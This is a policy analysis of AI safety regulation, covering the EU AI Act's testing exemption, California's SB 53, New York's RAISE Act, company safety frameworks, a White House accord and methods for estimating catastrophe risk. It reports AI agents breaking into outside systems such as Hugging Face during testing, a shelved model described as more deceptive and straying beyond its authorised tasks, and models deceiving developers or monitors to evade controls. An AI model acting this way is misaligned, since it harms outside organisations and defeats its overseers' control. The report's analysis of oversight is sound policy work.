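An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official pointed to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agent attacked, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its position makes sense as policy, because the exemption exists to protect research, not to excuse damage to outsiders. The Act's text supports the position less well, since the exemption depends on whether a model has been released or put to use, not on who the test harms.

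Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier argued that using a model internally may count as putting it into service, even if no customer ever sees it. This argument could help the Commission, because the exemption for testing might no longer have protected OpenAI or Anthropic if their own staff were already using the models concerned in their work. The Commission would have to establish this for each model. A company that intended to sell a model would probably find it harder to claim the separate exemption for AI created and used solely for scientific research.

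On the wording alone, Scannell has the better case. That exposes a weakness in a law modelled on product safety, where the danger normally begins when a customer gets the product. An AI agent with an internet connection can harm outsiders while it is still being tested. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its release, or its developer could lose control of it. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, had already warned that agents did not fit neatly into the Act's main categories. The Omnibus did not change the exemption for testing, and its negotiators had settled the main points in May, before either company disclosed the break-ins.

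### A failed cycle, or a law passed in time?

Critics of fixed cycles can point to failures at nearly every stage. The proposal left out the technology that soon became the most important. Standards were not ready when companies needed them. The compute threshold was out of date before anyone could enforce the duties that depend on it. The first serious incidents raised a question the drafters had apparently not considered. More than five years passed between the proposal and enforceable duties for the most capable models.

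Defenders of the Act can argue that the EU would have responded much later without it. If the EU had started work only after the break-ins of summer 2026, a law that took as long as the AI Act would have entered into force in about October 2029, or in spring 2027 at the speed of the Omnibus. With the Act in place, officials could demand information within weeks of the disclosures. The delayed duties also mostly concern hiring, credit and product safety. A biased hiring tool can do serious harm, but nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. The Omnibus left the timetable for general-purpose models intact.

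The defenders are more persuasive about the Act's powers. A duty to assess serious risks and a right to inspect a model remain useful as AI changes, so it made sense to create them early. The critics are more persuasive about its details, because a threshold based on a number of computing operations or a list of uses goes out of date much sooner. It was also partly luck that the Commission had its powers when the agents escaped. A year earlier, developers would have had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Giving officials the right to demand information from August 2025, and postponing only the fines, would have reduced that risk without burdening companies much.

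The first broad scheduled review of the Act is not due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet from the Act about how well such reviews work. Legislators have already changed it once, well before then, under political pressure.

The usefulness of the early powers depends partly on the dispute over testing. If the Commission opens investigations and the EU's courts accept its argument, officials will be able to use the Act to respond to an incident that its drafters did not foresee. If the courts side with the companies, the Commission will have powers over released models but not over the tests in which these agents escaped. Legislators would then have to narrow the exemption, probably against the wishes of the companies that benefit from it.

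## How American laws, company safety frameworks and voluntary pledges are updated

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from a few states, the developers' own safety frameworks, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Each took less time to produce than the AI Act, but they differ in who can change them and who, if anyone, can punish a company for breaking them.

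| Instrument | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Legislature and governor | Nearly nine months from bill to signature in 2025 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | About six months from passage to signature in 2025 | State attorney general |
| Company safety framework | The company | As long as the company's own approval takes | Usually nobody, though some laws now refer to frameworks |
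| White House accord | The president and the companies | Two months to add dates | Nobody |

### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly and a written safety and security protocol, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, was that the bill covered all large models whatever their risk, instead of high-risk models of every size. Newsom also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

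He then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, they agreed that lawmakers should consider factors besides a model's size, and they put particular weight on risk assessments by outsiders. They also argued, in a passage GovTech quoted, that a state could protect its residents and still leave room for federal action.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so his main objection to the earlier bill applies to it too. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have controlled how developers prepared for training, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "light-touch approach". The heaviest duties apply only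 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of its catastrophic risks and state how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

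The law's threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage, comes with a condition about how the harm happens. In a single incident, a model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
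- escape the control of its developer or user

If a fraudster used a chatbot to write rumours that set off a $2 billion bank run, the loss would be large enough, but the incident would probably not count, because the model would have done none of these things.

### Incidents the law doesn't reach

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

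Most categories of qualifying incident require actual injury or damage. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts if it kills or injures someone. A catastrophic risk counts once it has caused harm. The only category that requires neither injury nor damage is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

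The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 are not known to have injured anyone. As worded, California's SB 53 probably did not require their developers to report the break-ins to the state unless the agents had also deceived them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway. But regulators need to hear about near misses to get warning of a catastrophe, and SB 53 lets companies decide whether to report most of them.

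California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. These definitions determine who must comply, so updating them would not change which kinds of incidents developers must report. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to enact them. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have been easier to update in this respect because it would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold through regulation.

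California moved quickly by the standards of most legislatures. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, and the law took effect at the start of 2026. With a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon grew about eightfold in that year, far less than during the AI Act's three years.

The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest of the large developers. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $15 million for the same company. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and makes it easier for them to sue over retaliation, which gives it some extra force.

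By November 2026, Newsom wanted the state to do much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies, broaden incident reporting, and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

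One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had long argued for licensed private regulators. California has already enacted part of that idea. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The rest are still recommendations, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the legislature and his successor will decide what happens to them.

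### New York's law and the attempts to override it

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires faster incident reporting. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

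New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Officials have used some of the time since to set up the offices that will run it. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Developers could begin registering in November. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). That team will also police digital scams and threats to privacy (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026).

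Some legislators already want a stronger law. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing power. The proposal appeared two months before the first act was due to take effect. Passing a modest law first gave New York an office, a register of developers and a team of lawyers, all of which a stricter law would need, though critics of slow lawmaking could call the timing proof that the first act was out of date before it took effect.

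Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Trump's main spending bill included a moratorium on state AI rules until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president cannot repeal them by order. The White House later proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. In July 2026, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed it as proposed but not enacted. A rival House bill, which Kornbluh describes, would set federal minimum requirements and let states go further.

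A reasonable argument for federal preemption is that a developer selling one model nationwide should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. California applied the same reasoning in SB 53, which bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it replaced local rules with a state one. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties of its own, no American statute would oblige developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks.

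### Frameworks that companies write and rewrite

A safety framework is supposed to work like an if-then rule that a company applies to itself, pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a company might decide that once a model correctly answers 80 percent of some hard questions about pathogens, its safeguards must withstand 200 hours of attempts by experts to get dangerous answers out of it. If the model reaches that score and its safeguards fail that test, the company should pause development or release until the safeguards improve.

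Few frameworks are that exact. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They marked each one against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion:

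| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that much of the shortfall does not come from unsolved science, since at least one company had already promised each measure counted there. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long had suitable arrangements, such as a senior executive responsible for risk. The median score for having such an executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

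The weakest parts of the companies' safety frameworks are the ones that matter most for rare catastrophes. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without defining them. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps, including a pause in development, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

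The scores have limits, partly because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, whose staff helped devise the standard they applied. They scored only companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The results are better evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to their frameworks than that the companies are careless.

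Frameworks can also become weaker. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. One argument for this change is that a company's restraint achieves less if its rivals show none. But if several developers reserve the same right, a single careless release could lower standards at all of them.

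SB 53 makes such changes more visible. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, it does not need anyone's permission, and the change can take effect before the public learns of it. The law also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks and exact promises carry more legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

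### Two companies that held back

In the autumn of 2026 two leading developers held back without a government order. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

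This is roughly how a framework should work. After a test went badly, OpenAI gave up a release faster than any agency could have ordered it to. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the test and decided when a later model was good enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

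*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. So small an effect is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors can keep training. The estimate suggests that one company acting alone cannot postpone dangerous capabilities by much. The delay could still be worthwhile, since better security could be valuable even if dangerous models arrive on almost the same date.

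### A "morally binding" accord

The federal government's main response to the summer's break-ins was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

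In the voluntary accord that AI CEOs signed with Trump, the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start", and its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves a stricter system possible.

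The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

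These dates came quickly, the first just three months after the signing, when a federal agency might still be drafting a proposed rule. But a company can meet the December deadline for auditors just by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline to finish and don't have to publish what they find. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

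The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. A company that falsely announced that it had met the accord's safety standards might therefore break California law, even though it could not be sued for ignoring the accord. Nobody has tested this yet, and a company could avoid liability by saying little.

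The government's own testing of models is also voluntary, and much of it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which federal officials review frontier models. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Test questions that could help someone build a weapon can reasonably stay secret, but secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on which models officials examine and what happens if one fails. Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

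### What experts expected in early 2025

Some experts had anticipated this reliance on disclosure and voluntary measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND in January and February 2025. In the study, 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures that might give developers reasons to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, so the specialists answered the same questions over three rounds and could revise their views after seeing how the group had responded.

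The specialists were not optimistic about most of the measures, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. The specialists also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggested concentrating on steps that do not need federal involvement.

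This forecast has held up fairly well. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, while California and New York have. Both states' laws mainly require disclosure, and the federal government has chosen voluntary standards. The experts' scepticism about mandates looks less justified. California now has a register of AI auditors, its governor has endorsed compulsory testing, and New York's legislators are considering licensed audits. None of these steps yet requires a frontier developer to pass an audit, but they go well beyond what seemed likely in early 2025.

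The break-ins are the obvious reason for the change. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Political feasibility can change within months of an alarming event, so a low feasibility rating in 2025 is weak evidence about what will be feasible in 2027.

The study also measured opinions rather than results, and voluntary standards may be easy to adopt yet achieve little. Kornbluh cites a GAO investigation in which staff posed as attackers. Four leading chatbots, all from companies that had published safety frameworks, helped them plan a bombing and sabotage of the power grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. This is evidence against relying on voluntary safeguards, but it does not prove that compulsory ones would have stopped the investigators.

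### What the faster instruments gave up

The accord and most company frameworks gained speed by leaving out enforcement. SB 53 is a partial exception, because California passed an enforceable law in under nine months, but it did so by making the law less strict. Legislators could agree quickly on a duty to publish a framework because they left its contents to the companies.

Companies can also weaken their safety rules quickly. The freedom that let OpenAI shelve a model in September would also let it lower its standards in a month when a rival was ahead. A statute is slow to tighten, but a company under commercial pressure cannot loosen it by itself. Against a catastrophe that might happen only once, even strong protection may be of little use if it lapses at the wrong moment.

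Lawmakers could keep much of the speed by setting different rules for tightening and loosening a framework. A company could tighten its framework at once, but would have to give the state 30 days' notice before loosening it, instead of publishing the change up to 30 days afterwards. Regulators would then have time to object or warn the public. A company might respond by promising less from the start, so the state would also have to require some minimum content, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and a named person with the power to stop a release. California's proposed baseline standards could do this, and although they would take longer to write than a pledge, the study of company frameworks suggests that officials could begin by copying promises that at least one developer has already made.

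## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

A state can limit the risk a developer takes only if someone can tell when the developer has exceeded it. Suppose the limit were a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe for each new model. The developer would have to show that an event with no precedent was that unlikely, and the regulator would have to check the argument.

### Asking experts and forecasters

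In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters spent months predicting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

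Surveys of AI researchers are larger but harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, the median was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most, and surveys of researchers may have a milder form of the same bias.

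Tokson's statement that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent is true only at the top of the range from the 2023 survey. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share in that survey was between 37.8 and 51.4 percent.

The best recent figures come from a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a group of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

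| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves, especially in the next few years. They also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The same experts saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and superforecasters saw a 70 percent chance. If these forecasts are roughly right, a catastrophe under a threshold like California's is more likely than not by 2050.

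Forecasts like these also include guesses about what governments will do. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. A forecaster might think the risk would be 10 percent without new rules, but answer 2 percent because they expect strict ones. If the government then decided against strict rules because 2 percent seemed low, the risk by that forecaster's estimate would be 10 percent. To judge a rule, officials need one estimate with the rule and one without it, and most surveys supply only one of these.

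### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good predictions, and forecasters of human extinction from AI have none of these.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

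A good theory can help estimate the probability of events that have never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI risk depends on inventions, companies and governments, for which no comparable theory exists.

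That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is little evidence that someone can forecast rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they predict, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

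Under logarithmic scoring, a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. F and G differ on only about one event in a hundred, and usually by very little, so F's average advantage is at most about 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck changes each score by about 0.3 points. Because averaging reduces the effect of luck only with the square root of the number of forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F would score higher than G. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

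Those numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, most of which are not rare. A fairer test would give both forecasters the same thousand events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent. G would expect ten of them to happen, and F about five. The actual number will usually be close to five, so roughly a thousand well-chosen questions could show that G's forecasts are too high.

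Testing a 1 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would take hundreds of separate cases, but there is only one world in which to observe AI development. If the estimate were correct, 300 cases would all pass without a catastrophe only about 5 percent of the time, so that result would cast serious doubt on it. Forecasters could demonstrate skill at predicting other rare events, such as dam failures, but that skill might not carry over to AI.

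Results from the 2022 tournament support this part of the critique. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But people's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is the better figure. They also give little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if anyone does.

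Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify it. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof, but an official who wants the most accurate estimate has to consider errors in both directions. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

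They do support predicting milestones, such as AI's effect on employment, because these predictions come true or fail soon enough to show who is good at making them. Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind the expert panel.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Tokson replied that forecasters can estimate the probability of each step toward a catastrophe even if the catastrophe itself has no precedent. In a typical scenario, someone builds AI that is more capable than people, its goals conflict with human interests, and it then displaces or destroys humanity. Forecasters can base the first estimate on areas where computers already outperform people, such as chess. They can base the second on the many cases of AI systems doing something their designers did not want, including one that deleted data it was supposed to sort. They can base the third on past extinctions caused by invasive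 animals or humans. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the whole scenario, provided that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened.

This makes the reasoning easier to check but doesn't make the estimate much more precise. If reasonable estimates for each step range from 10 to 50 percent, the product ranges from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, which is about as wide as the disagreement among the tournament's AI experts. But people can see which step they disagree about. Evidence that current models deceive their testers, for instance, would affect estimates for the second step but hardly change those for the first.

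Defenders of forecasting also argue that numbers reveal hidden disagreements. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried colleague puts it at 10 percent. The sceptic sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a whole country within five years, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent if it happened. The colleague sees an 80 percent chance of such a blackout, and would barely change the estimate of catastrophe if it happened but would lower it to about 8 percent if it did not. They cannot settle their argument about catastrophe, but in five years they will know who was right about the blackout. If they had only called the risk "serious" or "speculative", neither would have learned anything from the outcome.

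Good forecasts of one-off events are possible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But forecasters have much less evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction than they had about the invasion, when they could follow news of troops gathering at the border and draw on many earlier wars.

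The strongest reply, which Phillips-Robins relied on, is that officials who do nothing have also made a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching. The engineers had only expert judgement to cite, not large statistical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that officials must sometimes act on rough judgements and still object to presenting a guess as a measurement. Publishing a range with the reasons for it, as the tournament's organisers did, answers much of that objection.

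### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

A very low estimate has a further problem, however carefully someone has calculated it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a scientific report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

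P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and the risk would be 1 percent in that case:

- if the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- if it is wrong: 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000

The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have also made serious errors when they had every reason to be careful. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction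 involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The formula's weak point is the assumed 1 percent risk if the argument fails. If that risk were only one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, and the possibility of error would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. An error in a safety argument also does not necessarily mean there is danger. Physicists once calculated that a particle collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw in the reasoning, but their corrected estimate was even lower.

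The argument applies mainly to very small estimates. If a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 5 percent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong makes almost no difference, and a larger chance of error could move the figure down as easily as up. Ord and colleagues therefore give a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have shown that the risk is one in a billion, but no reason to raise the panel's estimates.

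Using several independent arguments for safety can reduce the risk that all of them are wrong. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. A developer might similarly rely on both testing a model's abilities and monitoring its behaviour. But a model that is good at deceiving its testers might also deceive its monitors, so the two safeguards could fail together.

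### Methods from nuclear power and insurance

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents worse than any they had seen. The method they developed in the 1970s, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a fault such as a burst pipe and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Many of the failure rates come from records of pumps and valves, and multiplying the probabilities along a path that ends in a meltdown gives the chance of a meltdown happening that way.

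The same method would, in principle, work for an AI-assisted biological attack. Suppose ten people a year try to get a model's help. The model's filters fail against 5 percent of them, a tenth of those obtain the materials, and 2 percent of those make and release a weapon. The expected number of attacks per year is 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one every thousand years. These figures are invented, but a regulator could use real ones to compare safeguards. For example, halving the filters' failure rate would halve the expected number of attacks.

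The calculation is wrong if the steps are not independent. People who can defeat the filters are probably also better than most at getting materials and using them. If half of them got the materials and 20 percent of those succeeded, there would be an attack every twenty years on average. Safeguards at nuclear plants can also fail together from a single cause, as when the 2011 tsunami knocked out several backup generators at Fukushima. Estimating AI risk is also difficult because attackers adapt to safeguards and a new model may make last year's failure rates useless.

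Risk assessment also covers only the disasters somebody has thought of. To identify more of them, *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes that an agency write a detailed story about a possible disaster and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and write another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent from easily available ingredients, makes it in a school or company laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars.

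Keeping the two groups apart is meant to prevent a story from seeming more probable just because it is vivid, since underwriters who didn't help write it can dismiss it as far-fetched. The stories could be useful even if nobody trusted the probabilities. The subway story shows where police or laboratories could interrupt the plot, for example by checking who uses the equipment.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. But they mainly estimate the cost of the attack, not its probability, so the exercise is a precedent for the easier half of the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for imagined disasters can't be checked against real events and that writers tend to imagine events like those they already know.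 A misaligned AI system might even choose a kind of harm that nobody had written about. The method could therefore improve understanding of known dangers while leaving the total risk uncertain.

### What a trial with novices can settle

Researchers can directly measure some steps toward a catastrophe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

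This is better evidence than a model's score on written questions, and it counts against the claim that those models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. In mid-2025, someone estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack should have lowered the probability they gave to that step.

A trial of this size can still miss an effect that matters. If 5 percent of novices would succeed without AI, a group of about 76 people would have about four successes. If AI doubled that to eight, the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet doubling the success rate would double the number of attacks if the same people kept trying. The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who might benefit more from AI than novices do.

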